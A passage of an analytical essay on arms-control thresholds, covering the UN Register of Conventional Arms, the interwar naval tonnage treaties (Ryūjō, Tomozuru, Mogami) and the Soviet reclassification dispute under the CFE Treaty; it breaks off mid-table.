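Some governments withhold information for security reasons. The 2016 experts acknowledged that such concerns sometimes led states to send incomplete returns even for the existing categories. They considered this acceptable in a voluntary register, since an incomplete return was still more useful than none. They also recognised that some states consider figures on their military holdings sensitive.

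Most states did not report the information that the UN merely invited them to give, which fits this picture. Between 1992 and 2016, only 54 states ever declared their holdings, and only 48 declared what they had bought from their own factories. The 2003 group failed to agree on a stronger request for either kind of information. In 2016 some experts called the arrangement unfair to countries that import their weapons, because those countries reveal their purchases while arms producers can keep theirs secret. That year's group still left reporting of domestic purchases voluntary.

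This is good evidence that governments are reluctant to reveal how many weapons they own and make, but much weaker evidence that anyone drew the categories to hide a particular type of weapon. A government that wants to conceal a purchase of tanker aircraft does not need a gap in the definitions, because it can leave out the entry or send no return without penalty.

A government that wants its neighbours to know about equipment outside the categories can report it voluntarily, and some do. Britain's return for 2025 included two recovery vehicles among the equipment it had sent to Ukraine, according to *Tanks, Missiles, and 184,000 Drones*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The Netherlands likewise lists bridge-layers and recovery vehicles under the Arms Trade Treaty.

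A secretive government does, however, have some reason to prefer the present categories. If the form had a row for tankers, a country with a well-known tanker fleet would invite questions by leaving it empty, and those questions do not arise when there is no row. Perhaps a few governments have opposed changes for this reason, but we cannot tell from the United Nations report of 2016, which attributes no argument to a named country. The reviews show that the gaps keep readers from learning about tankers, bridge-layers, small warships and short-range missiles, but they do not show that any government intended this.

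### Is the Register only for weapons of attack?

This argument visibly influenced one decision, in 2016, when the experts who saw the Register as a list of offensive weapons argued for "seven plus one" instead of an eighth category and the group recommended a trial of it. The gap that remains in the main categories is a fairly open compromise.

The same idea helps to explain why the Register excludes most ground-to-air missiles. But in 2003 the experts added shoulder-fired missiles, which soldiers use mainly to defend themselves against aircraft. The experts called this an exception, and fear of terrorism was a good reason to make it. Still, these missiles would have been among the last to qualify if the Register strictly listed weapons for attack, so governments evidently set that principle aside when they cared enough about a weapon.

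The principle can't explain the delays over size limits either. A 50 mm gun, a 400-ton gunboat and a rocket that flies 20 km can all take part in an attack, yet the 2016 group put off the proposals that would have covered them. It also put off proposals for tankers, bridge-layers and other equipment that an invader needs.

### The value of a nil return

The argument about paperwork depends on the nil return, in which a state declares that it has nothing to report. This takes much less work than a full return, for which officials may need figures from the customs service, the security forces and the arms industry. Widening any category makes it more likely that a small country will have to file a full return.

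The 2016 experts had reason to worry about this, because nil returns had fallen much faster than other returns. The United Nations report gives each year's total and the percentage that were nil returns, so the approximate numbers can be calculated.

| Year of reporting | All returns | Share that were nil | Nil returns | Returns with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 113 | 53% | 60 | 53 |
| 2012 | 52 | 25% | 13 | 39 |
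| 2013 | 69 | 34% | 23 | 46 |
| 2014 | 59 | 31% | 18 | 41 |
| 2015 | 54 | 26% | 14 | 40 |

Between 2007 and 2012 the number of returns submitted to the Register each year fell by 61, and nil returns made up about 47 of that drop. Other governments learn from a nil return that a country has bought no tanks or fighters, so the experts valued it as highly as a return full of figures. They were understandably wary of a change that would make more countries fill in the longer return.

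Small arms were the main worry, because almost every country imports some rifles or pistols for its soldiers. An eighth category would have turned many nil returns into full ones. The "seven plus one" formula avoids this. In its 2025 call for returns, UNODA asked for a nil report from any government that had traded nothing in the "seven main categories", so a country that had imported only rifles could still file one.

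Supporters of a wider Register replied that countries troubled by gun violence would take more interest in a register that covered guns, and that this could outweigh the extra work. Neither side had much evidence. The UN had asked all member states for their views, but from 2013 to 2015 only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union answered. Some experts therefore wanted to wait for a new questionnaire, while others pointed out that successive groups had been discussing small arms for 16 years.

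The figures do not suggest that wider categories drive states away. The Register still received 113 returns in 2007, after the limits for artillery and warships had both been lowered. Reporting slumped over the next five years as dozens of governments stopped filing nil returns. The category descriptions did not change in that period, so a new definition was not the cause.

Participation has risen since then. UNODA counted 74 reporting states in 2023, a year after the experts added drones with rotors and moved small arms closer to the main list. But some of the increase may come from a counting rule rather than from more reporting. Since the 2016 review, the UN has counted a country with a rolling nil return as a participant in every year the return covers.

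Even if the fear of extra work was exaggerated, it may have influenced the experts. It explains the delay of some proposals better than others. A warship minimum of 150 tons would affect many small coastal states that buy patrol boats, and a lower artillery limit would affect armies with old, light guns. But extra work is a poor explanation for leaving out tanker aircraft. Few countries buy them, and those that do usually have other weapons to report in the same year, so the Register would lose almost no nil returns by adding them.

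### One objection can be enough

The 2003 group approved its report by consensus, so in practice any member could block a recommendation. Its members came from 24 countries, including India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and all the major powers. Annan reported that the group "was unable to reach consensus" on changes to some of the categories, so the consensus rule is part of the UN's own explanation for why those changes were not made.

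A small calculation shows how demanding such a rule is. Suppose each of *n* members has a probability *p* of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is

$$P = (1-p)^n$$

If each member has a 5 percent chance of objecting and a single objection blocks a proposal, the proposal passes about 29 percent of the time in a group of 24 and about 44 percent of the time in a group of 16. Under majority voting it would almost always pass. These percentages are only an illustration, because they assume that experts decide independently, and in practice allies tend to agree and diplomats trade concessions. But they show how a proposal can fail in review after review even though nearly everyone supports it.

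The rule also helps explain why many changes took an odd shape. Shoulder-fired missiles were added as an exception, small arms got a trial form, and drones with rotors went into the comments column for six years. Each step gave supporters something while letting opponents say that the main structure had not changed.

The General Assembly does not need consensus, so a majority could in principle vote for wider categories than the experts propose. It adopted the 2025 recommendations despite 25 abstentions. Up to 2013, however, it endorsed each expert group's recommendations. This deference makes some sense for a voluntary register, because a majority cannot force the outvoted states to report under the new categories. If a major arms exporter stopped reporting in protest, the Register could lose more information than a new category would add.

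Consensus allows a few objections to keep a gap open, but the UN's published reports rarely show why a state objects. It may have something to hide, believe in the focus on offensive weapons, or have too few staff to fill in the forms. Russia recently gave a different reason, which concerns what happens to the definitions outside the Register.

### When other rules borrow the definitions

In October 2025, two months before the Assembly's vote, a Russian delegate told its disarmament committee that Moscow was "skeptical about the attempts of certain countries to expand the scope of the register". The quotation comes from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), which is not an official record. The delegate said others had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes. The delegate also supported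 the Register as a key means of spotting dangerous build-ups of arms.

If an embargo forbade the sale of anything in the seven categories to a certain country, an exporter could still sell that country ground-to-air missiles on ordinary trucks, because category VII excludes them. If the UN then added such missiles to the category, a new embargo with the same wording would forbid the sale. An existing embargo might forbid it too, if its text follows the Register's current descriptions rather than those in force when the Security Council adopted it. Widening a category can therefore lose an exporter a contract under an embargo, even though it only adds a line to a government's voluntary report to the Register.

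Russia's objection has good answers. The 2016 experts noted that the Security Council had used the Register's definitions in only two embargoes, and that it could choose whichever categories the situation required. Russia can also veto any new embargo in the Council, so widening the Register would not by itself lead to one that Russia opposed. The objection is stronger for existing embargoes and for countries without a veto. But it doesn't show that Russia was responsible for earlier delays. Russian experts belonged to the 2003 and 2016 groups, and both groups agreed on some changes.

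Some of the 2016 experts shared Russia's caution, warning against altering the structure of the seven categories because others had long used them as a point of reference. Each new use makes the categories harder to change, since a change that suits a voluntary register may be awkward for an embargo or an export treaty. A state can therefore oppose a change without objecting to more openness.

Article 5(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty handles this problem by tying members to the Register's descriptions as they stood in December 2014. According to Holtom's briefing, those descriptions set the minimum for the national control list that each member must keep, which defines the items that nobody may export or import without permission.

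The fixed date should make the Register easier to change in one respect, because treaty members can accept a wider category at the UN without taking on a new legal duty. But it also preserves the old gaps in the minimum that members' control lists must cover. The treaty encourages members to cover "the broadest range of conventional arms", but each would have to decide to go further.

Having two versions of the list also creates work for officials. The 2016 experts noted that states could use the same figures for the Register and for other reports on their arms trade, which saves time for a small ministry. The further the UN descriptions move from those of 2014, the more carefully officials must check which weapons belong in which report. That gives some governments another reason to leave the Register as it is, although there is no sign that the treaty's negotiators chose the date for this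 purpose.

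## Does a size limit change what gets built?

Unlike the UN Register, the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 used size thresholds to determine which warships a government could build. If a ship's design grew past a threshold, the navy could lose that ship or have to give up another to make room for it.

### The limits of 1922 and 1930

Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. The treaty limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It defined a new capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. A 10,001-ton cruiser was therefore legally a capital ship, and the five powers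 had agreed to start building almost no capital ships for ten years.

The Washington Naval Treaty let its signatories build as many ships as they liked below 10,000 tons. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. The conference gave up on limiting cruiser numbers, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog. The negotiators took the 10,000-ton limit from Britain's existing Hawkins class.

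The London Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap for Britain, Japan and the United States by setting totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty text, which the naval history site NavWeaps published as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also exempts two groups of fighting ships. Ships of 600 tons or less did not count toward the totals, whatever their weapons. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons did not count if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, at most four guns above 3 inches and a design speed of at most 20 knots. A ship that slow could escort merchant convoys but could not keep up with a battle fleet.

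| Threshold | What happened to a ship above it |
|---|---|
| 600 tons (1930) | It counted towards a total, unless it was slow and lightly armed |
| 1,850 tons, or a gun above 5.1 inches (1930) | It counted as a cruiser instead of a destroyer |
| Gun above 6.1 inches (1930) | It counted as a heavy cruiser: at most 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan |
| 10,000 tons, or a gun above 8 inches (1922) | It became a capital ship, which the navy could hardly ever build |
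| 10,000 tons for a ship that carries aircraft (1922 to 1930) | It counted as an aircraft carrier |

The exemptions also limited what governments declared. Within a month of laying down or completing a cruiser, destroyer or submarine, a government had to tell the other parties the ship's displacement, dimensions and largest gun, but it did not have to do this for exempt ships.

### Weighing a ship without its fuel

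All these limits refer to standard displacement, which the Washington Treaty defines as the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". No ship ever went to sea without fuel and reserve feed water, which is spare water for the boilers.

The American delegates objected to the simplest measure, which would have included some of the fuel. Their ships had to cross the Pacific, so they needed far more fuel than ships built for the Mediterranean. Suppose the limit had been 10,000 tons with full tanks, and an American cruiser needed 3,000 tons of oil where an Italian one needed 1,000. The American designer would have had 7,000 tons left for hull, engines, armour and guns, and the Italian 9,000. Leaving out fuel gave both designers 10,000. Naval Gazing points out that the American ship would still have been somewhat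 weaker, but by much less.

The choice of measure was thus a concession to one country, but it determined where the thresholds fell for everyone. The Japanese carrier *Ryūjō*, for example, had a planned standard displacement of about 7,900 tons and could carry 2,490 tons of oil. With full tanks it would have weighed nearly 10,400 tons, so a treaty that counted fuel would have treated it as a carrier from the start.

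The Washington Treaty let ships that were already complete keep the tonnage their own navies had given them instead of using the new measure, so the early totals added up weights that countries had calculated in different ways.

### *Ryūjō*, a carrier below the definition

Navies expected aircraft carriers to exceed the 10,000-ton limit, so the Washington Treaty put them in a separate category and capped Japan's total at 81,000 tons. But the treaty defined a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft. Smaller ships built for the same purpose did not legally count as carriers, so Japan could build any number of them.

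Japan laid down *Ryūjō* in November 1929 to use this gap. To save weight, the designers gave it a light hull with hardly any armour and a single hangar. Five months later the London Treaty changed the definition to include any such ship "whatever its displacement", so the unfinished *Ryūjō* took up about a tenth of Japan's carrier allowance.

While the ship was under construction, the navy doubled its planned number of aircraft from 24 to 48, perhaps to get more use out of a ship that would now count in full. The builders added a second hangar on top of the first, which made the narrow ship top-heavy. After two rounds of rebuilding between 1934 and 1936, its standard displacement was about 10,400 tons, above the threshold it had been designed to stay under.

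The redesign was lawful and required no lie about the ship's weight or purpose, because under the rules of 1929 a 7,900-ton carrier did not count toward Japan's carrier tonnage limit. Japan completed no other carrier of this type after the definition changed, which suggests that the threshold was the main reason for building one so small. One ship is weak evidence, though, and *Ryūjō*'s stability problems would have put many admirals off building another anyway.

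The negotiators closed the gap by changing a few words, but the same article of the London Treaty left another. It said that a landing deck did not make a cruiser a carrier, provided the ship was not designed solely for aircraft. Another article let each of the three largest navies fit such decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage.

### A destroyer's weapons on 527 tons

In 1931 the Japanese navy wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers, but each would have counted toward the 105,500 tons of destroyers that the London Treaty allowed Japan. According to Hideo Kobayashi's case study *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, the navy cancelled them and ordered torpedo boats of under 600 tons for the same work near the coast. It planned twenty, with a design weight of 527 tons each. Together they would have added 10,540 tons to the fleet that did not count under the treaty, about a tenth of the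 destroyer allowance.

The navy still wanted three 12.7 cm guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. The designers used light alloys and welding to save weight, but the main guns were a type made for full-sized destroyers. After its launch, the first boat, *Chidori*, weighed 30 tons more than planned, and its centre of gravity was 30 cm too high. On trials it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots. The shipyard added bulges to the sides of the hull, and the boat then passed a test with a sharper turn.

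*Tomozuru*, the third boat of the class, joined the fleet in February 1934 with the same changes. It capsized in a storm on 12 March, sixteen days after completion, and 100 of its crew died. *Capsizing of Torpedo Boat*, a United Press Association newspaper item, gave its weight as 527 tons, so the design figure was public. The boat weighed more than that when it capsized, partly because it had some fuel and water aboard. The navy recorded 737 metric tons, or about 725 treaty tons, for its trials, and reports of the accident describe its condition that night as close to its trial condition.

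The official inquiry blamed poor stability, and Kobayashi blames both the officers who demanded so many weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed to them. Kojima (2021), in *A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru*, thinks poor stability is an incomplete explanation. He reconstructed the hull from surviving plans and calculated how it would behave in the wind and waves that witnesses reported. He found that the boat had just enough stability to stay upright with the wind coming diagonally from behind. He concludes that it first broached, meaning that a wave from behind swung it round until it lay side-on to the sea. By the same calculation, its stability in that position was slightly too low to keep it upright.

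Kojima's result makes the treaty one cause among several, since a captain on another course might have brought *Tomozuru* home. But he also reports that the boat scored only 0.483 on the navy's safety index, when it should have scored at least 1.0. Designers free to build a 1,000-ton ship would have provided that margin much more easily. A ship can also be overloaded with guns without a treaty. Kobayashi compares *Tomozuru* with the *Vasa*, a Swedish warship that capsized in 1628 after its king had made severe demands on the builders.

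The navy rebuilt the surviving boats and the salvaged *Tomozuru* with lighter guns and half the torpedo tubes. Their standard displacement rose to 600 tons, exactly the limit for exemption. The navy also cancelled the other sixteen boats and replaced them with the Ōtori class, which displaced 840 tons. Because the Ōtori boats were over the limit and carried torpedoes, they were not exempt, and any that Japan completed before the treaty expired at the end of 1936 should have counted toward its destroyer total.

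A new treaty of 1936, which Japan did not sign, dealt with this kind of boat by adding limits on armament and speed to the limits on size. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, minor war vessels had a lower limit of 100 tons and could not carry torpedoes or exceed 20 knots. *Tomozuru* carried torpedoes and was faster than 20 knots, so it would not have qualified.

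### The *Mogami* class and its two sets of guns

By 1931 Japan had built or started all twelve heavy cruisers the London Treaty allowed it, but it could still build cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches (155 mm), within a total of 100,450 tons. The navy therefore ordered the four ships of the *Mogami* class with fifteen guns each, of exactly 6.1 inches. The ships were designed so that the navy could later replace these guns with 8-inch ones, which it did from 1939, after the treaty had expired.

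The guns were lawful. The Washington Treaty forbade governments to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for guns above 6 inches, so its negotiators had thought about weapons that a navy might add later. But neither treaty had a similar rule for cruisers that could take larger guns. If Japan had fitted the larger guns before the end of 1936, the ships would have counted as heavy cruisers and put Japan over the limit of twelve.

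Japan falsely declared 8,500 tons per ship. The design weight was 9,500 tons, and the first ships came out at roughly 11,000. Shipyards often exceed a planned weight by accident, which may explain some of the last 1,500 tons, but the declared figure was already 1,000 tons below the navy's own design. The four ships were counted as 34,000 tons of Japan's allowance when they should have been counted as about 44,000. At 11,000 tons, each ship also violated the Washington Treaty, regardless of how many Japan built.

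| | Threshold | Planned or declared | Actual standard displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ryūjō* | 10,000 tons | 7,900 tons | About 7,900 when completed, 10,400 after rebuilding |
| *Chidori* class | 600 tons | 527 tons | About 535 to 560 when completed, 600 after rebuilding |
| *Mogami* class | 10,000 tons for each ship, 100,450 for all light cruisers | 8,500 tons | About 11,000 |

A foreign navy could suspect the lie but had no right to inspect the ships. It could estimate their weight from their dimensions:

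$$\Delta = \rho \cdot C \cdot L \cdot B \cdot d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the displacement, $\rho$ the density of seawater, $L$ the length at the waterline, $B$ the width, $d$ the draft (the depth of the hull below the waterline), and $C$ the share of a box with dimensions $L$, $B$ and $d$ that the hull fills. Length and width are visible in a good photograph, but the draft is hidden underwater and changes with the load. If Japan gave the true length and width, it had to understate the draft by about 23 percent to make an 11,000-ton ship appear to displace 8,500 tons.

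In a comment under the article, Naval Gazing's author guesses that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent this way before the cheating became obvious. The *Mogami* class exceeded its declared weight by 29 percent. The guess may be based partly on these ships, which the article calls probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

Experts noticed that the numbers were odd. When British intelligence briefed the Royal Navy's chief designer on the official figure in 1935, he reportedly said the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". *Unfit for the Sea?*, a later newspaper report in Papers Past, repeated rumours that the ships were unstable but still gave their weight as 8,500 tons.

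The United States also stretched the rules when it converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The Washington Treaty allowed 33,000 tons for each ship, but each weighed 36,000 when finished. The American government argued that an allowance of 3,000 tons for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack covered the difference, and its records listed the ships at 33,000 tons with a note. That reading was generous, but other governments could dispute it openly, which they could not do with a secret design weight.

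### How to look for bunching

Bunching is an unusual concentration of items just below a threshold, a sign that designers responded to it. To measure it, an analyst counts the items in a narrow band below the threshold and subtracts the number that would probably be there if the threshold did not exist:

$$\text{Excess} = N_{\text{observed}} - N_{\text{expected}}$$

The London Treaty's figures allow a rough test for heavy cruisers. The table assumes each navy used its full allowance of ships and tons. No ship could lawfully exceed 10,000 tons, so an average close to that limit means nearly all the ships were close to it.

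| | Heavy cruisers | Total tons | Average | Ships between 9,000 and 10,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 10,000 | 18 |
| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 9,787 | At least 12 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 9,033 | Probably 8 |

The British total is 3,200 tons short of fifteen ships at the limit, so at most three ships could be more than 1,000 tons below it. Japan's average is lower because it had a group of smaller ships alongside a cluster at the limit. Eight ships of 10,000 tons and four of 7,100, the standard displacement of its Aoba class, add up to exactly its total of 108,400.

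At least 38 of the 45 ships therefore fall in the top band. If their weights had been spread evenly between 7,000 and 10,000 tons, only 15 would, so the excess is at least 23 ships. A different assumption about the spread would change the size of the excess but probably not eliminate it.

Designers probably built many of these ships up to 10,000 tons, so the cluster does not show that they cut ships down to meet the limit. Pen and Sword's summary of its book *Warships After London*, on the fleets that followed the 1930 treaty, describes a competition in "treaty cruisers" of the maximum size with several 8-inch guns. A navy that expected its rivals to build 10,000-ton ships had little reason to order one of 8,000. Japan's cruisers grew from 7,100 tons in the Aoba class to an official 10,000 in the Myōkō class that followed. In that case the limit worked as a design standard and made ships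 bigger.

Ships may also end up at similar weights because their engineers face similar problems. A fast ship with eight or ten 8-inch guns and enough fuel to cross an ocean needs a large hull with or without a treaty. Rounding also makes the weights look more alike. The treaty lists the American programme as fifteen ships totalling exactly 150,000 tons, and shipyards do not build that precisely.

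False reporting also produces a cluster. Four of Japan's eight ships at the limit belonged to the Myōkō class, and later reference works give that class a standard displacement of 11,633 tons. At that weight, the four ships fall outside the band. An analyst who finds bunching in declared figures therefore also needs the real weights to tell whether designers built to the limit or officials misreported the ships' size.

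The strongest evidence of redesign is a record of what the designers wanted before they considered the rule. Kobayashi provides such a record for the torpedo boats, since the navy had asked for 1,000-ton destroyers. The next best evidence comes from a change in the threshold, because a cluster of designs made to stay under the old limit should move when the limit does.

### Would anyone redesign a ship to escape the UN Register?

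In 2006 the Register cut its minimum size for warships from 750 tons to 500. If shipyards had been designing boats to stay out of the Register, boats just below 750 tons should then have become rarer and boats just below 500 tons more common. An analyst would need a commercial list of the world's warships to check this.

There seems to be no documented case of a weapon designed to escape the Register. Many weapons fall below its thresholds, but there are obvious military reasons to make them small. An explosive boat of a few tons is cheap and hard to hit, and its builders would not make it a hundred times heavier if the Register disappeared.

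A government that wants a ship close to a threshold can build what it wants and let the ship count, redesign the ship to stay below, or build the larger ship and lie about it. If it cares only about cost, it will choose the smallest of

$$P, \quad D, \quad q \cdot S$$

*P* is the loss from letting the ship count, and *D* is the loss from redesigning it, including any drop in performance. *q* is the chance that others discover a lie, and *S* is the loss if they do.

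For the torpedo boats, *P* was a share of Japan's destroyer tonnage. The navy judged *D* to be smaller than *P*, but it was wrong about *D*, because it had to rebuild the boats and many other ships after the capsizing. For the *Mogami* class, the treaties provided for no inspections, so *q* was low enough to make lying attractive. Under the voluntary Register, *P* is close to zero, and no admiral would give up a hundred tons of fuel or guns to keep one ship out of a total.

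The naval treaties therefore show that some thresholds change what people build, but not that all do. Redesign becomes worthwhile when exceeding a limit would hurt the builder more than staying below it, as it later did for chip designers under American export limits. If an embargo used the Register's definition of warships, a shipyard selling a 510-ton boat would have a reason to design a 490-ton one.

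## Can equipment leave the count by changing its label, owner or place?

Taking a tank out of a count is easier than keeping a warship under a tonnage limit, which required changing the ship. A government can hand the tank to another service or send it by rail to another region. The Soviet Union did both around the signing of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in November 1990.

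The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact negotiated the treaty to remove the danger of a surprise attack in Europe. It limited heavy weapons between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains and let the parties inspect one another's bases. States had to destroy or convert whatever exceeded the limits, so they had far more reason to keep a weapon out of the count than they do under the UN Register.

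### Five categories and their ceilings

The two alliances had equal ceilings, and a "sufficiency rule" limited any single state to about a third of the combined total. The limits in the table come from the *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) that the White House sent to the US Senate with the treaty. The Soviet holdings are those Moscow declared in February 1991, as reported in Koulik and Kokoski's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (1991), a SIPRI study.

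| Category | Main test | Limit per alliance | Limit per state | Soviet holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 metric tons unladen, with a gun of at least 75 mm that turns full circle | 20,000 | 13,300 | 20,725 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Armour and cross-country capability; carries an infantry squad, or weighs at least 6 tons and has a gun of at least 75 mm | 30,000 | 20,000 | 29,890 |
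| Artillery | At least 100 mm, mainly for indirect fire | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,938 |
| Combat aircraft | Armed and equipped to attack targets, plus other versions of the same aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 6,611 |
| Attack helicopters | Guided weapons and an integrated system to aim them | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,481 |

Governments copied these categories for the UN Register. The rule for weighing a tank leaves out fuel, ammunition, crew and removable explosive armour, which is similar to how the naval treaties measured ships.

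Much of the apparent dispute between NATO and the Warsaw Pact about numbers disappeared once they agreed on definitions. In 1988 and 1989 the two alliances published widely different totals for their forces. NATO had counted artillery from 100 mm upwards, while the Warsaw Pact had counted guns from 75 mm and mortars from 50 mm. According to Koulik and Kokoski, officials on both sides privately accepted in 1989 that the figures did not differ significantly after allowing for the counting rules.

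The treaty also covered armoured bridge-layers, a force multiplier that the UN Register leaves out. Each alliance could keep only 740 with active units and had to store the rest. The Warsaw Pact had 1,580, so it had to store 840.

### How the holder decides what counts

Article III of the treaty counts every item in the five categories that is in the area, with seven exclusions. Weapons do not count while a factory is building or testing them, while a state uses them only for research, or while they belong to a historical collection. The exclusions also cover retired weapons awaiting disposal, weapons awaiting export, and weapons that cross the area within seven days on their way elsewhere. Some types of armoured vehicle and helicopter also do not count if internal security forces hold them.

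A government could abuse these exclusions by declaring that a depot full of tanks was for export or research. The treaty therefore limits how many weapons some of them can cover. For example, a state can exclude retired weapons only up to 1 percent of its declared holdings or 250 items, whichever is greater. All seven exclusions must also match the state's "normal practices". The State Department's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* gives the example of a state that had long used about 50 tanks for research and suddenly claimed 500. The other parties could reject that claim.

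If a state reports an unusually high number of excluded items in at least three annual returns in a row, it must explain why when another party asks. Other parties can raise a complaint sooner.

Several rules depend on who holds the weapon:

| Equipment in the area | Army or air force | Internal security force | Navy, based on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tank or artillery piece | Counts | Counts | Counts, though Moscow disagreed |
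| Armoured personnel carrier | Counts | Does not count | Counts, though Moscow disagreed |
| Infantry fighting vehicle | Counts | First 1,000 do not count | Counts, though Moscow disagreed |
| Combat aircraft | Counts | Counts | Separate limit of 400 per state |
| Multipurpose attack helicopter | Counts | Does not count | Not allowed |

An interior ministry has ordinary uses for armoured personnel carriers, which helps to explain why the ones it holds do not count. It has less obvious need for howitzers. The treatment of naval aircraft was a political compromise. Soviet delegates insisted on leaving out their land-based naval aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the negotiators could not settle the matter in the treaty. They wrote a separate declaration limiting each alliance to 430 such aircraft. According to the federation's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the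 declaration was politically but not legally binding and excluded maritime patrol aircraft.

### Three army divisions join the navy

When the parties exchanged figures at the signing, the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces. They belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence units, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operated nuclear missiles), civil defence, internal security forces and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training organisation. In February 1991 the Soviet Union accepted that the DOSAAF weapons and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces counted. It still left out almost 5,500 items, according to the State Department's account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

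Much of this equipment had recently belonged to the army. The Soviet Union had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to the navy as coastal defence units and claimed that the treaty did not limit them. Such a transfer changes the exclusion factor *X* from 1 to 0 in the formula for a register's total, even though the guns, the armour and often the barracks stay the same.

The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) later gave the numbers for all but the civil defence units:

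| Holder | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | None | 1,701 | None | 1,701 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 | 5,439 |

Koulik and Kokoski give a total of 5,457 with civil defence included, so those units probably held only about 18 items.

The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, rejected the claim. A British minister told Parliament in March 1991 that his government did not accept it, according to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates. The US government refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union complied.

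American officials disagreed about the motive. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger* (1991), Pentagon officials called the transfer "plain old chiseling". A State Department expert thought the Soviet General Staff was making a point about navies, which the United States had insisted on keeping out of the talks. He added that the Soviet military had lost the buffer of its allies' territory and wanted to keep as many weapons in Europe as it could.

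B. Omelichev, first deputy chief of the General Staff, wrote that the reorganisation had begun in 1987 to protect the coast against NATO's superior landing forces. The negotiations opened only in March 1989, so by his account the army had not invented the coastal divisions to escape the treaty. He also argued that naval forces had never been a subject of the talks, and the mandate for the talks did cover only ground, air and air defence forces.

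But the treaty's text is much stronger evidence than its mandate. Article III covers all tanks in the area unless an exclusion applies, and it has no exclusion for navies. The parties also needed a special declaration to keep land-based naval aircraft out of the count, which would have been unnecessary if naval ownership were enough to exempt a weapon. Omelichev's date bears on the army's motives, but a tank in the area counted under Article III even if the navy had acquired it in 1987.

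Moscow openly acknowledged the transfers, so Koulik and Kokoski treated the dispute as a problem of compliance more than of detection. The 5,500 items were a modest part of the Soviet arsenal, but American officials called the claim a "treaty-buster" because accepting it would have invited similar readings of other clauses. Any government could then have removed another division from the count by signing an order.

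### The settlement of 14 June 1991

The American and Soviet foreign ministers reached a deal in Lisbon on 1 June, and the Soviet Union announced its terms at a special conference in Vienna two weeks later. The other 21 signatories accepted them in statements of their own. All of these statements were legally binding, although they were not part of the treaty.

The navy kept its equipment, but the Soviet Union agreed to cut an equal amount elsewhere so that its forces as a whole stayed within the limits. This added 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces to the cuts it already owed. The required artillery cut more than doubled, from 763 pieces to 1,843 on Koulik and Kokoski's figures.

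The Strategic Rocket Forces kept their 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits, on the grounds that these were used for internal security. In return, they could not acquire more carriers, or any tanks or artillery. The navy's ground units had to accept inspections and supply the same details as the army.

Moscow also gained some concessions on the extra cuts. It had to destroy or convert only half of the 933 tanks, rounded up to 467, and half of the artillery and of the 972 armoured vehicles inside the treaty's area. It could move the rest east of the Urals and destroy an equal number of items there, which did not have to be the same ones. Other states could watch that work by satellite but had no right to send inspectors.

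The drafters wrote of equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which left open whether the treaty limited the navy's tanks, so neither government had to admit that it had misread Article III. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament in July that the Soviet Union would "in practice" comply.

Under the clause most useful for later disputes, all land-based equipment in the five categories counts "irrespective of assignment", unless a text specifically exempts it. No text exempted civil defence units, so their equipment could not be left out of the count either.

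The clause settled whether a naval tank counted, but not always which country's total it counted toward. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's Black Sea Fleet kept a coastal defence division and a marine brigade in Crimea. In the mid-1990s these units had 271 tanks, 749 armoured vehicles and 208 artillery systems. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they officially counted as Ukrainian although Russia controlled them. Ukraine therefore had to fit these weapons under its own limits, and its officials said they were in no position to eliminate them.

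### The weapons east of the Urals

The navy dispute involved far fewer weapons than an earlier movement that broke no rule. The treaty limited equipment west of the Urals and took its starting figures on the day of signature. Between January 1989 and that day, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 items east of the mountains, or about fifteen times as many as its naval units held. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) explains where they went:

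| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
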